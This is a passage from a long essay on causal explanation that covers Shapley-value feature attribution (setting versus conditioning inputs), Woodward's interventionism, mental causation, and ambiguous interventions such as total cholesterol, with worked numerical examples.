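|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1/2, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x2 | (0, 1/2) | (0.2, 0.3) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

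As the correlation increases, conditioning gives increasingly similar answers for the three models, and eventually the same answer. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the corresponding effect in linear models with normally distributed inputs. An input's credit depends only on how far it is from its own mean when the inputs are independent, but also depends on the other inputs when they are correlated.

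### The case for setting

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who popularised Shapley values in machine learning, defined them by conditioning on features. Because this was hard to compute, they approximated it by setting the features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Shapley values should instead be defined by setting.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the properties of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the model. In the lamp example, typing 0 in place of 1 doesn't move a switch. The numbers cause the output, and we can change any of them without knowing what connects the switches in the room. The setting option computes the expected output when we set some inputs and leave the rest with their usual joint distribution. Their main example is the model f = x1 with two inputs that always agree. Conditioning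 gives the second input a credit of x1/2 − 1/4, which is never zero, even though the model doesn't use that input.

They also tested linear models numerically, using simulated data with three or ten inputs and smartphone recordings of people's movements. The benchmark for each input was its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Shapley values computed by setting inputs came closer to this benchmark than those computed by conditioning on them. This is expected, because in a linear model the values computed by setting equal the benchmark, apart from sampling error. The tests therefore show how far conditioning departs from the benchmark, but the reason for choosing that benchmark has to come from the argument about causes.

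This argument seems correct if the question is which inputs the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that setting inputs implicitly assumes that they "can be intervened on independently". This is true of the numbers typed into a model but may be false of the things they describe.

### The case for realistic data

The main objection to setting is that it runs the model on input combinations that never occur. In the lamp example, the credits can depend heavily on the model's outputs for these combinations. Suppose a model gives the right answers on (0, 0) and (1, 1), but outputs a on (1, 0) and b on (0, 1). When the two inputs always agree, setting gives the first input a credit of 1/4 + (a − b)/4 at (1, 1). Any departure from an equal split comes from a and b, which have no effect on any real prediction. If a = 9 and b = 1, the credits are 2.25 and −1.75, although the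 two credits must sum to 1/2.

A developer could exploit this if x2 is a sensitive characteristic, such as an applicant's ethnicity, and x1 always matches it. Replacing the model x2 with the model x1 would leave every real decision unchanged but reduce the credit for ethnicity from 1/2 to 0. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) warns that explanations based on unrealistic inputs can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features, and develops ways to compute Shapley values from realistic data only. The credit of 0 correctly describes what the new model computes, but someone investigating discrimination would also need to know that the decisions still follow ethnicity exactly.

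Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) argue in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that setting is sensitive to model behaviour that may be irrelevant in practice, and that conditioning depends too much on the distribution of the data. Blöbaum and Minorics also co-wrote the 2019 defence of setting. Their new method, ManifoldShap, runs the model only within the region where realistic data lie, which protects it from unrealistic combinations of a and b. But any method that uses only (0, 0) and (1, 1) must give the same answer for all three lamp models, because their outputs are the same at those two points.

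Another approach uses knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) credits an input with its total effect on the prediction, including effects through other inputs, and separates the direct part from the indirect part. *RelShap* (2026) uses the example of a linear model, αx1 + βx2, in which the first input determines the second. If the second input has the value b and a mean of 2.5, setting the inputs separately gives it a credit of β(b − 2.5). RelShap transfers half of this credit to the first input.

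In the lamp example, suppose that a rod makes the second switch follow the first, but not the reverse. RelShap's rule then gives (1/2, 0) for the model x1 and (1/4, 1/4) for the model x2. These values make sense if we want to know the effect of someone in the room moving the first switch. They would be misleading in the original caretaker example, where the switches share a cause and moving one doesn't move the other.

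As of 2026, researchers do not agree on a single method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend setting variables for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning on them for risk management. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software set variables by default, although this can inflate the apparent importance of correlated variables. That paper develops statistical inference for the conditional version, for which existing packages lack confidence intervals with established guarantees.

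People who read the explanations may not share the concern about realism. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing input separately. This variant ignores even the correlations among the missing inputs, so it produces more impossible combinations than ordinary setting does. A clear explanation can still depend heavily on how the model behaves where it has had no data. The same concern applies to off-distribution states inside a network.

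Avoiding these combinations altogether, though, has a drawback for causal explanation. If the model is f = x1 and the switches always agree, the second input predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. The only way to show that it has no effect by running the model is to give the model a combination that never occurs.

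## Independent fixability: variables tied by definition or constitution

The caretaker's two switches always agreed because he set them that way, but anyone could have set one differently. Other variables are tied together by definition or constitution. Suppose a café that sells only tea and coffee sells 40 cups of tea and 60 of coffee one day, for a total of 100 drinks. No manager could raise the total to 120 without changing at least one of the other two numbers, because the total is their sum.

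Woodward's condition of independent fixability excludes sets of variables like this one. Michael Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, quotes the definition from a 2011 draft. A set of variables meets the condition if and only if, for each value a variable can take on its own, an intervention could set the variable to that value while independent interventions set every other variable to any value it can take on its own. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, summarize the version Woodward published in 2015 as requiring that possible interventions can bring about any combination of the variables' values.

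A combination of values counts as "possible" here if definitions, logic, mathematics, part-whole relations and metaphysics allow it, even if nobody has the tools to produce it. Tea sales and coffee sales meet the condition if they are the only two variables we consider. Tea sales and total drink sales do not, because the café can't sell 60 cups of tea but only 40 drinks in total.

Independent fixability depends on whether combinations of values are possible, whereas statistical independence depends on how often they occur. The switches that always agree are therefore perfectly correlated but independently fixable. Variables can also be pairwise statistically independent without being independently fixable. If the variable D records the caretaker's mistakes, and he makes one on half of all days, then any two of the three variables are statistically independent. But the set of three fails Woodward's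 condition, because nobody could turn both switches on and also make them disagree.

### Modularity and a toaster

Modularity is the possibility of disrupting one causal relation while leaving the rest intact, as with the jammed barometer. Hausman and Woodward defended it in a 1999 paper. Woodward had already written in 1997 that his discussion of "autonomy", an econometric notion close to modularity, closely parallels Hausman's ideas about independent alterability in explanation.

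Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that causal systems need not be modular. She distinguishes two versions of the idea. On one version, it must be possible to replace the laws for a single effect with a law that fixes its value, while every other law stays the same. On the other, each effect must have a cause all its own, which can bring it to any value in its range whatever the other effects are doing. In a linear system, this private cause is the separate u in each equation:

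x₁ = u₁  
x₂ = ax₁ + u₂

An experimenter can then find out whether x₁ affects x₂ by varying u₁ and holding u₂ fixed.

Cartwright's main counterexample to private causes is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, releasing a lever that pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. The lever plainly causes the rack to move, but the rack is bolted to the lever, so as long as the toaster is intact, nothing can move the rack except by moving the lever.

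Someone could remove the bolts, and the lever would break the circuit without moving the rack. This suggests that the toaster is modular in the sense of replaceable laws even though the rack has no private cause. Cartwright counts the bolts among the facts that make the toaster work as it does, not among the causes operating inside it, and she sees no reason to assume that a suitable rearrangement is always possible. She imagines a sealed device that works only in a vacuum, so nobody can get through its cover to affect one step without affecting all of them. A believer in universal modularity would have to say that nobody could build such a device, or that its steps don't cause one another.

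She also denies that experimenters need modularity. Suppose turning a dial by one notch raises x₁ by 2 units and x₂ by 1 unit, and the outcome then rises by 11. An experimenter who knows that each unit of x₂ adds 3 to the outcome can attribute the other 8 to x₁, or 4 per unit. A dial that moved only x₁ would make the arithmetic easier, but the experimenter would still need background knowledge, namely that the dial affected the outcome in no other way.

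Cartwright also criticizes Hausman. In his 1998 book, he writes that the belief that causes make their effects happen "presupposes the possibility of intervention" and also presupposes that laws do not connect all the causes of an event with one another. Cartwright finds it odd that whether C causes E should depend on how C comes about. She prefers a weaker view, closer to Hume's, on which people may have acquired the concept of causation by manipulating things, but causes can exist where nobody could manipulate them separately.

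Her cases are a good reason not to make private causes part of the definition of causation, but they don't show that we could do without independent fixability. Her devices satisfy it, because the definition of a lever's position doesn't determine the position of a rack.

### The exclusion argument

Many philosophers believe a decision is related to the brain somewhat as the café's total is related to its tea and coffee sales. They hold that mental properties supervene on physical ones, so a person's decision can't change without some change in her brain. Non-reductive physicalists add that the decision is not identical to the brain process, partly because different brain processes could realise the same decision. They also hold that the decision can have physical effects. Jaegwon Kim argued that this position leaves nothing for mental properties to cause.

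Baumgartner builds an argument of this kind from Woodward's own definitions of cause and intervention. Let M be a woman's decision to raise her arm, P the brain process on which that decision supervenes, and Y the rising of her arm.

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Y therefore has one, and we can suppose that it is P.
2. M supervenes on P without being identical with it. M can't change unless P does, and this tie between them is not causal.
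3. For M to be a direct cause of Y, some intervention on M must change Y while P stays fixed. But nothing can change M while P stays fixed.
4. An intervention on M may not affect Y by a route that bypasses M. But whatever changes M also changes P, and P affects Y by a route that doesn't include M.
5. So no intervention on M with respect to Y is possible, and M does not cause Y.

Markus Eronen suggested leaving P out of the set of variables. This deals with step 3, because P is then not among the variables to hold fixed. Step 4 remains, because Woodward's definition of an intervention covers every other cause of Y, whether or not it is in the model.

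Baumgartner shows that restricting the definition to the variables in the model would count ordinary spurious causes as genuine ones. For example, an experimenter might check the air pressure and set the barometer's needle to match. If the model leaves out the pressure, it contains no connection between her action and storms except through the needle. Her action would then count as an intervention, and the needle would count as a cause of storms.

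Gebharter and Sekatskaya develop a version that drops premise 1 and uses only sets of variables that are independently fixable. Suppose that M causes Y. Then some acceptable set contains M and Y but not P, and some intervention on M changes Y. If we replace M with P in that set, the new set is acceptable too. Since every change in M comes with a change in P, P also causes Y, and whatever intervenes on M also causes P. The supposed intervention therefore reaches Y by two routes, which the definition forbids. So it isn't enough to require that M and P never appear in the same model.

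### Woodward's amendment

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind rest on mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed when we assess a causal claim. He proposes to exempt supervenience and definition from both of his earlier definitions. As Baumgartner reconstructs the result:

- An intervention on X may reach Y through X, or through a variable that is related to X by supervenience or definition.
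- In testing whether X causes Y, we hold the other variables fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition.

The experimenter who watches the air pressure still fails to intervene, because the needle doesn't supervene on the pressure. But someone who changes M may now change P as well, and M causes Y if Y changes when she changes M.

Woodward supports the exemption with cases in which nobody would want to hold the lower-level variables fixed. One is total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. Another is a drug trial, where we can describe the drug by its large-scale properties or by its chemistry. Researchers can't give patients the drug without changing the chemistry of what they take, yet nobody infers that the drug has no effect on recovery. Brad Weslake makes the same point with Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If we show it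 a scarlet card, we can't take away the redness and leave the card scarlet, but it would be silly to conclude that the redness made no difference.

Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, still defends this view. He says that an intervention on a higher-level variable simultaneously changes its lower-level realiser in a way consistent with the higher-level change, and that the realiser should not count as a potential confounder.

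Even with the amendment, Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, counts a higher-level variable as a cause only if setting it to a given value has the same effect, or the same probability distribution over effects, however that value is realised, at least in nearly all cases. For example, many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and the temperature explains the pressure because the differences between these arrangements hardly affect the pressure.

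Suppose P can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and M is 1 when P is 3 or 4 and 0 otherwise. If Y is 5 whenever P is 3 or 4 and 0 otherwise, then setting M to 1 has a definite effect on Y. If Y is 5 when P is 3 but 9 when P is 4, then the effect of setting M to 1 depends on which value P takes, and M fails Woodward's condition. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by setting P to 3 and then to 4 and comparing the values of Y.

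Woodward also requires a cause and its effect to be distinct, and some higher-level variables may not meet this requirement. Suppose we call something a sleeping pill only if it makes the person who takes it sleep. Then nobody could take a sleeping pill and stay awake, so taking one and falling asleep are not independently fixable. Rellihan (2024) argues that Woodward's framework creates problems for mental causation if functionalism is true, because functionalists define mental properties by their causal roles.

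### Can the data tell M from P?

Baumgartner accepts that the amended definitions allow a decision to cause an arm to rise. He objects that no experiment could support this over the rival view that only the brain process does anything. Take the case in which Y is 5 when P is 3 or 4 and 0 otherwise, and let f(P) be 1 for those two values of P and 0 for the others. These three equations then give the same result in every possible case:

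Y = 5M  
Y = 5f(P)  
Y = 2M + 3f(P)

Turning on one switch alone would have separated the three formulas for the lamp. Separating these formulas would require setting M to 1 while P is 1 or 2, which the definition of M rules out.

According to Baumgartner, Woodward replies that two causal graphs that agree about every possible intervention represent the same causal structure, so the only question left is how best to draw it. Baumgartner answers that the preference for a graph with an arrow from M would then be a convention, and someone could just as well adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would always leave M without one. If the preference is more than a convention, he says, then Woodward's definitions assume that M is a cause, which the other side denies.

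He also finds that the amended definitions give the decision very little causal independence. Suppose the brain process sends a signal to the motor cortex, activity there follows, and the arm rises. The decision can be a direct cause of the signal, but, like the brain process, it can affect the later steps only through the signal.

Baumgartner's objection depends on what kind of variable M is. He agrees that a sum can't be confounded with the numbers it adds up, because it has no causal powers apart from theirs, and he says much the same about red and scarlet. He thinks the drug researcher also assumes a single process, which she can describe in more or less detail. Non-reductive physicalists who believe a decision has causal powers of its own can't make that assumption. They treat M and P as different properties that might each affect Y, and experimenters normally hold one such variable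 fixed while testing the other.

This seems right, but it limits the objection as well as Woodward's analogies. If M is defined in terms of P, there is no further fact about which of them causes the effect, and Woodward's exemption is harmless. The readout in the restaurant-review network is an example, since the researcher calculates it from two activations. If someone claims that M contributes something beyond P, no intervention could support the claim. Baumgartner himself notes that Woodward never said interventionism could settle that dispute by experiment.

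*Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism* (2025) still presses the objection. It argues that the evidence is equally compatible with the view that mental properties have no effects, and concludes that interventionists have to rely on metaphysical background assumptions.

A similar problem affects mechanisms and their parts. A common test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is whether changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. When a heart beats faster, its muscle cells contract more often, but these contractions are part of the beating, not a separate effect of it. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, show how to adapt Woodward's theory so that the test doesn't treat constitution as causation, but find that the adapted theory allows no direct evidence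 of constitution. They propose an additional criterion that provides indirect evidence, based on the fact that manipulations of the whole also change its parts.

### Matched groups

Baetu thinks Woodward's amendment weakens experimental control. Woodward writes in 2015 that it is "inappropriate to control for supervenience bases" when testing a property that supervenes on them. In Baetu's view, this excludes possible confounders because of an assumption about how they relate to the variable under test. Experimenters normally have to rule out rival explanations, and a study that can't distinguish between two explanations remains inconclusive even if someone classifies one of them as non-causal.

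He argues that much of biomedical research does not need to hold other variables fixed. Holding them fixed works for a patient with chronic pain, who can serve as her own control, but not for one with influenza, who will usually recover anyway. Researchers instead compare a treated group with an untreated group that is similar in all relevant respects. The background may change during the trial as long as it changes in the same way in both groups, and researchers do not have to list the background variables first.

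Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 anxious patients to therapy intended to change their beliefs about danger, and 100 others to no therapy. Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups start with similar brains and beliefs. The untreated patients' brains also change over the weeks, so the experiment doesn't hold P fixed. Still, if the treated patients end up calmer on average, the therapy probably made the difference.

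But the therapy changed the patients' brains when it changed their beliefs. Comparing the groups shows that the treatment works, but not whether it works through M, P or both. Baetu recognises this, and says that matched groups deal with the demand to hold variables fixed. Doubts about whether an intervention affected only its target, he says, concern what the variables physically represent, and only more information about the world can resolve them. His proposal is therefore a good answer to step 3 of the exclusion argument but does not answer step 4. If P is just a more detailed description of M, more information may show that there was never a second cause to rule out, which is close to what Woodward says.

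Eronen argues in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation* that psychologists can realistically control other causes only at the level of groups, and that findings about groups don't justify conclusions about individuals. For example, if treated patients score an average of 2 points better on an anxiety test, every patient may have improved by 2 points, or half may have improved by 6 while the other half got worse by 2.

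### Changing the notion of supervenience

Eronen and Daniel Brooks argued in 2014 that the mistake was to bring supervenience into interventionism at all. They have a point, because supervenience alone doesn't tell an experimenter whether to treat P as a confounder. "M supervenes on P" means only that M can't change unless P does, which is true of a café's total sales, the redness of a card and, if the physicalists are right, a decision. Yet Baumgartner accepts that sums and colours raise no problem of confounding, while he leaves the question open for decisions. The experimenter therefore also needs to know why M can't change without P. But if every available way of changing a decision also changes the brain, dropping the word "supervenience" won't help her separate the two, because her data will be the same.

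Gebharter and Sekatskaya keep the notion but loosen it. Under strict supervenience, the value of P fixes the value of M with probability 1. Under their probabilistic version, each value of M still needs some value of P to realise it, and different values of M must go with different probabilities for at least one value of P, but P need not determine M. In their example, M has two values and P has four:

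| Value of P | Probability that M = m₁ | Probability that M = m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| p₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| p₄ | 0 | 1 |

If P is p₂, M could have either value. An intervention could therefore change M from m₁ to m₂ while P stays at p₂, and if Y then changed, that would be evidence that M affects Y. This blocks the exclusion argument, because changing M no longer requires changing P. The decision and the brain process are then, in effect, ordinary correlated variables, like the switches that agree on 90% of days.

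Gebharter and Sekatskaya support the change by comparing supervenience with causation. Philosophers once assumed that a cause must determine its effect, but many now accept causes that only make their effects more or less probable. Gebharter and Sekatskaya suggest that the assumption that supervenience must be strict may be similarly outdated. They also report that the philosopher Carl Craver considered non-strict supervenience and found it conceivable but neither well motivated nor helpful.

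The proposal creates a problem for physicalists, because if changing M can change a physical outcome while the outcome's supposedly sufficient physical cause stays the same, then that cause wasn't sufficient. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this, and say that a defender of mental causation can either give up the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause or limit mental causes to mental effects. The proposal also doesn't apply to variables that are defined in terms of others. For example, fixing tea sales and coffee sales also fixes their total, whatever theory of supervenience we adopt.

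### Citing M and P in one explanation

Suppose someone says that the woman's arm rose because of two factors acting together, her decision to raise it (M) and her brain state (P). If M strictly supervenes on P, this explanation fails Hausman's requirement on the separate-change reading, because she couldn't have decided differently with her brain in exactly the same state. P can sometimes change without M, as when a slightly different brain process realises the same decision, but the explanation still fails because the requirement applies to both factors.

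The causal reading of the requirement gives a less certain answer. Hausman's causal connections hold only between distinct events. If a decision and the brain process that realises it are not distinct, they would therefore count as independent, and the explanation would pass. This is another reason to prefer the separate-change reading, because two variables that nobody could possibly separate shouldn't count as independently variable.

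The requirement still allows us to cite M or P alone, or to combine either with something else. We can explain why the arm rose by saying that the woman decided to raise it and that nobody was holding it down. She could have made the same decision with someone holding her arm, or a different decision with her arm free. Her brain state could likewise vary independently of whether someone was holding her arm. We can also say that P realised M, provided we offer this as an account of what the decision consisted in and not as a second cause.

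Whether to cite "red" or "scarlet" depends on which colours the pigeon pecks at. If it pecks at anything red, "the card was red" is the better explanation, because it implies that a crimson card would have worked too. If it pecks only at scarlet, we have to cite the shade, because "the card was red" fails Woodward's condition that the effect be the same however the property is realised.

We can't ask how much of the outcome is due to M and how much to P. In the example where Y rises by 5, we could attribute all of the increase to M, none of it, or 2 of the 5 units, and any division would fit every possible experiment.

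## Interventions that change several variables at once

A fat-handed intervention changes the experimenter's target variable and, by a separate route, other variables that affect the outcome. Suppose a gardener wants to know how nitrogen affects her tomato crop, but the only fertiliser in the shop also contains phosphorus. If the crop improves, either nutrient may be responsible. Despite the name, using this fertiliser isn't an intervention on nitrogen in Woodward's sense, because it can also affect the crop through phosphorus. Woodward describes proper interventions as surgical, and Baumgartner and Drouet point out that the method's most powerful applications depend on manipulations this precise.

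The gardener's problem is her tool. She could look for pure nitrogen, but a second impure fertiliser would also do. Suppose a bag of the first brand adds 2 units of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus to a plot and raises the crop by 11 kg, while a bag of another brand adds 1 unit of each and raises it by 7 kg. If a unit of nitrogen adds a kilograms and a unit of phosphorus adds b, then

2a + b = 11  
a + b = 7

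so a = 4 and b = 3. Both brands are fat-handed, but together they separate the two nutrients. This works only if the effects simply add up, nothing else in the bags matters, and the brands contain the nutrients in different proportions.

Total cholesterol supervenes on the amounts of two substances in the blood, LDL and HDL, because it is their sum. Even a better tool couldn't change the total without changing at least one of them. The instruction "raise the total by 10" doesn't specify how much of the rise should come from each. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

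Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives a test that distinguishes the two problems. An intervention on X is well-defined for studying X's effect on Y if that effect would be well-defined under ideal interventions and researchers can identify the effect from the intervention they actually have. Total cholesterol can fail the first condition. The gardener fails the second when she has only one brand of fertiliser, and she can meet it by buying another brand.

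### Total cholesterol and heart disease

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines 2004) popularized an example in which researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. They don't know that LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. The diets differ in how much they change LDL relative to HDL, so experiments with different diets give different results.

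A small calculation shows how different the results can be. Let a person's risk score be R = 2L − H, where L is LDL and H is HDL (the formula is invented). Now raise the total by 10 units, and let p be the share of the rise that is due to LDL. LDL rises by 10p and HDL by 10(1 − p), so the score changes by

2 × 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(3p − 1)

| Rise in LDL | Rise in HDL | p | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
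| 10 | 0 | 1 | +20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/2 | +5 |
| 3⅓ | 6⅔ | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Each row correctly describes what can happen to the score when total cholesterol rises by 10. A larger trial wouldn't reduce the four answers to one. As Dong notes, the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error.

One response is to give the bounds, −10 to +20, which hold only if neither kind of cholesterol falls. If LDL rises by 20 and HDL falls by 10, the total still rises by 10, but the score rises by 50. If LDL rises by 10 and HDL falls by 10, the total stays the same, but the score rises by 30.

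Raising total cholesterol has a definite effect on the score if we hold either HDL or LDL fixed, but the effect depends on which one we hold fixed. Raising the total by 10 adds 20 to the score if HDL is fixed and subtracts 10 if LDL is fixed. Regressing the score on total cholesterol and HDL will therefore give a coefficient of 2 for the total, while regressing it on total cholesterol and LDL in the same patients will give −1.

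Another response is to average over the ways the total usually changes. Suppose that in one clinic, 60% of the patients whose total rises by 10 gain only LDL, and the other 40% gain only HDL. The average change in the score is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. In a clinic with the opposite proportions, it is 2. Both averages are correct, and each clinic can use its own for planning. But they partly reflect what the patients eat, so neither would reliably predict the change in a third clinic where people eat differently.

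Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities instead of a score. In their example, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if only HDL is high and 0.8 if only LDL is high, so setting the total to medium can produce either probability. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers a researcher could give about the effect of a medium level of total cholesterol. She could report the full range, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, say that she cannot tell, or report only one of the numbers. They call the last answer misleading, and it is the one a randomised trial would produce. If the trial used a drug that made HDL high and LDL low, the researchers would find a rate of 0.1, and their results would not show that a different drug could have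 led to 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines think this hidden ambiguity may help to explain why some experiments in psychology and medicine fail to replicate.

Whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on the effect in question. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for everyone with a medium total, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease. The total also meets Woodward's condition that a higher-level cause should have the same effect however it is realised. But HDL also causes another illness, "disease 1", which has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of a medium total on disease 1 is still ambiguous.

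### Detecting ambiguity from data

Researchers who had never heard of LDL and HDL could look for signs of the problem in their data. Suppose they measure total cholesterol, disease 1 and a "disease 2" that LDL causes. LDL and HDL are statistically independent in the example, so the two diseases are too. Half of all people have disease 2, whether or not they have disease 1. But among people with a medium total, the example's numbers imply that disease 2 affects about 78% of those without disease 1 and about 49% of those with it. Someone with a medium total and no disease 1 probably has low HDL, and if so, her LDL must be high.

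This pattern can mislead the standard methods for inferring causal graphs from data. These methods usually rest on two assumptions, according to Spirtes in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. The Causal Markov Assumption is that, if there are no hidden common causes, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its immediate causes. The Causal Faithfulness Assumption is that the only independencies are those the first assumption entails. Under these assumptions, two variables that are independent overall but dependent given a third look like causes of the third. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that a researcher who applies such a method here will infer that both diseases cause total cholesterol, when neither does.

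The mistake affects predictions about treatment. Raising total cholesterol by raising HDL makes disease 1 far more likely, but if disease 1 were a cause of total cholesterol and not an effect of it, changing the total would do nothing to disease 1. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous manipulations, their answer changes from "no effect" to "can't tell".

They can still draw some conclusions. In the version where the total alone fixes the probability of heart disease, anyone who knows a person's total learns nothing more about her heart from whether she has disease 1. This independence allows researchers to infer the total's effect on heart disease, even if they don't assume in advance that manipulations are unambiguous. (They do have to relax the Faithfulness assumption slightly, since the independence holds only for special values of the probabilities.)

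In the original version, by contrast, about 36% of people with a medium total and disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those with a medium total but without disease 1. The risk of heart disease therefore depends on more than the total, but the data would look similar if disease 1 protected the heart. Spirtes and Scheines also describe cases where the existing methods fail. They could detect the failure from the data in every such case they examined, but they had no general conditions for when this is possible.

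Casini and colleagues argue that tests of conditional independence alone can't detect an ill-defined variable. They also look at shocks, the independent outside influences that make each variable vary. If the two diseases caused total cholesterol, the total would normally have its own shocks, which would affect neither disease. But if the total is the sum of LDL and HDL, every shock to it also affects one of the diseases. So if the total shows the misleading pattern of independence and has no shocks of its own, they can conclude that it is ill-defined.

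This improves on testing for independence alone, but it needs favourable data. The statistical techniques for recovering the shocks work only if the shocks are not normally distributed. Researchers must also have measured an effect of each component. If they have data on dairy consumption, which affects LDL, but not on disease 2, the test no longer applies, and they can narrow down the possible graphs but can't be sure that total cholesterol is ill-defined. A trial that records only total cholesterol and heart disease would give them no usable data.

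### Requiring the same effect by every route

The economist Stephen LeRoy argues in *Implementation-Neutral Causation* (2015) that one variable's effect on another is unambiguous only if every intervention that produces a given change in the first has the same effect on the second. He calls such causation implementation-neutral. He would therefore not speak of "the effect" of total cholesterol on risk.

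*Reconsidering Causation* (LeRoy 2024) defines intervention and causation for linear models using external variables, which the model takes as given, and internal variables, which its equations determine. An intervention changes one or more external variables and leaves every equation in place, whereas Pearl's do-operator replaces an equation. An internal variable X causes another internal variable Y in the implementation-neutral sense if a directed path runs from X to Y and every path from X's external determinants to Y passes through X.

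The risk score fits one of his examples. If LDL and HDL are external and T is the total, we can write

T = L + H  
R = 2T − 3H

The score R = 2L − H, where L is LDL and H is HDL, can also be written as R = 2T − 3H, where T = L + H. One more unit of LDL raises T by 1 and R by 2. One more unit of HDL also raises T by 1, but it lowers R by 1 because HDL has a second path to R. The effect of T on R therefore depends on how T is changed, so it is not implementation-neutral. LeRoy calls such cases conditional causation. Here T would cause R conditional on H, with a coefficient of 2.

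This isn't much help with a sum. We could equally have written R = 3L − T, and then T would cause R conditional on L, with a coefficient of −1. LeRoy takes the equations as given and derives the causal relations from them, but nothing about the patients favours one equation over the other.

Conditional causation makes more sense in LeRoy's own example of a family choosing between an expensive private university and a cheaper public one. The family's income affects both the choice and the student's later earnings. If the student enrols at the private university because the family has become richer, her earnings will change by a different amount than if she enrols because she has won a scholarship. The family knows its income, so it wants to know the effect of enrolment given that income.

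Woodward could say that a rise in family income is not an intervention on university enrolment, because it also affects earnings by another path, and use the scholarship to define the effect instead. He could not exclude either change in the cholesterol case, because changing LDL and changing HDL are equally good ways of changing the total. LeRoy's condition fails in both cases, but a better choice of intervention can solve the problem only in the university case.

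When the condition holds, it supports a useful kind of explanation. If the score were 2L + 2H, a doctor who knew only that a patient's total had risen by 10 could conclude that her score had risen by 20. The rise in the total would explain the rise in the score, and the doctor wouldn't need to know what the patient had been eating.

A drawback is that many familiar causal claims fail the condition. With the original score, the doctor can't explain a patient's increased risk by her total cholesterol and has to mention LDL and HDL. LeRoy (2018), in *Implementation Neutrality and Treatment Evaluation*, warns that statisticians who don't model how people come to receive a treatment may attribute causation where implementation neutrality fails.

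To estimate effects from data, LeRoy also makes the strong assumption that external variables are statistically independent. If LDL and HDL turned out to be correlated, he would usually treat at least one of them as internal and add an equation for it. His definition of an effect requires only that external variables be "variation free", meaning that the possible values of one don't depend on the value of another. This condition is close to Woodward's independent fixability and allows the variables to be correlated.

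### Starting from the available actions

In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) take nearly the opposite approach and let causal claims depend on what people can do. They imagine a box with knobs on the front and a window showing a device made of arms and hinges. Geometry ties the hinges' positions to the arms' angles, so nobody can change them all independently. Four numbers describe the whole device, for example the horizontal and vertical position of one hinge and two angles. But we could choose a different four, and our choice affects whether a knob changes just one of them. Even opening the box and studying the mechanism might not settle which variable a knob intervenes on.

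A desk lamp with two arms is a simpler case. Knob 1 turns the lower arm at the base, carrying the upper arm with it, and knob 2 bends the joint between them. Suppose the lower arm is at 30 degrees to the desk and the joint adds 20, so the upper arm is at 50. Turning knob 1 by 10 degrees moves the lower arm to 40 and the upper arm to 60, while the joint stays at 20. If we describe the lamp by the angles of the lower arm and the joint, each knob changes one variable. If we describe it by each arm's angle to the desk, knob 1 changes both variables and knob 2 changes only the upper arm's angle.

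One cautious response is to make causal claims only about the knobs. Dong attributes a similar view to Paul Holland, who thought that only treatments, such as drugs and diets, can be causes. On this view, a doctor could talk about the effects of a diet but not of cholesterol. Janzing and Garrido Mejia reply that this avoids the hard questions by giving up on a causal understanding of what happens inside the box.

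They instead specify a set of elementary actions and derive the causal order from it. X causes Y if the set contains only two types of action: those that change X but preserve the relation between X and Y, and those that leave X alone but change the relation. In the lamp, knob 1 changes the lower arm's angle and keeps the upper arm 20 degrees above it. Knob 2 leaves the lower arm alone and changes the 20-degree difference. So the lower arm's angle causes the upper arm's angle.

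If we add a linkage that keeps the upper arm at 50 degrees to the desk when someone turns knob 1, moving the lower arm from 30 to 40 degrees reduces the angle at the joint from 20 to 10. The lower arm's angle now causes the angle at the joint, and neither arm's angle causes the other's. The linkage leaves the geometry the same and changes only the effect of turning knob 1.

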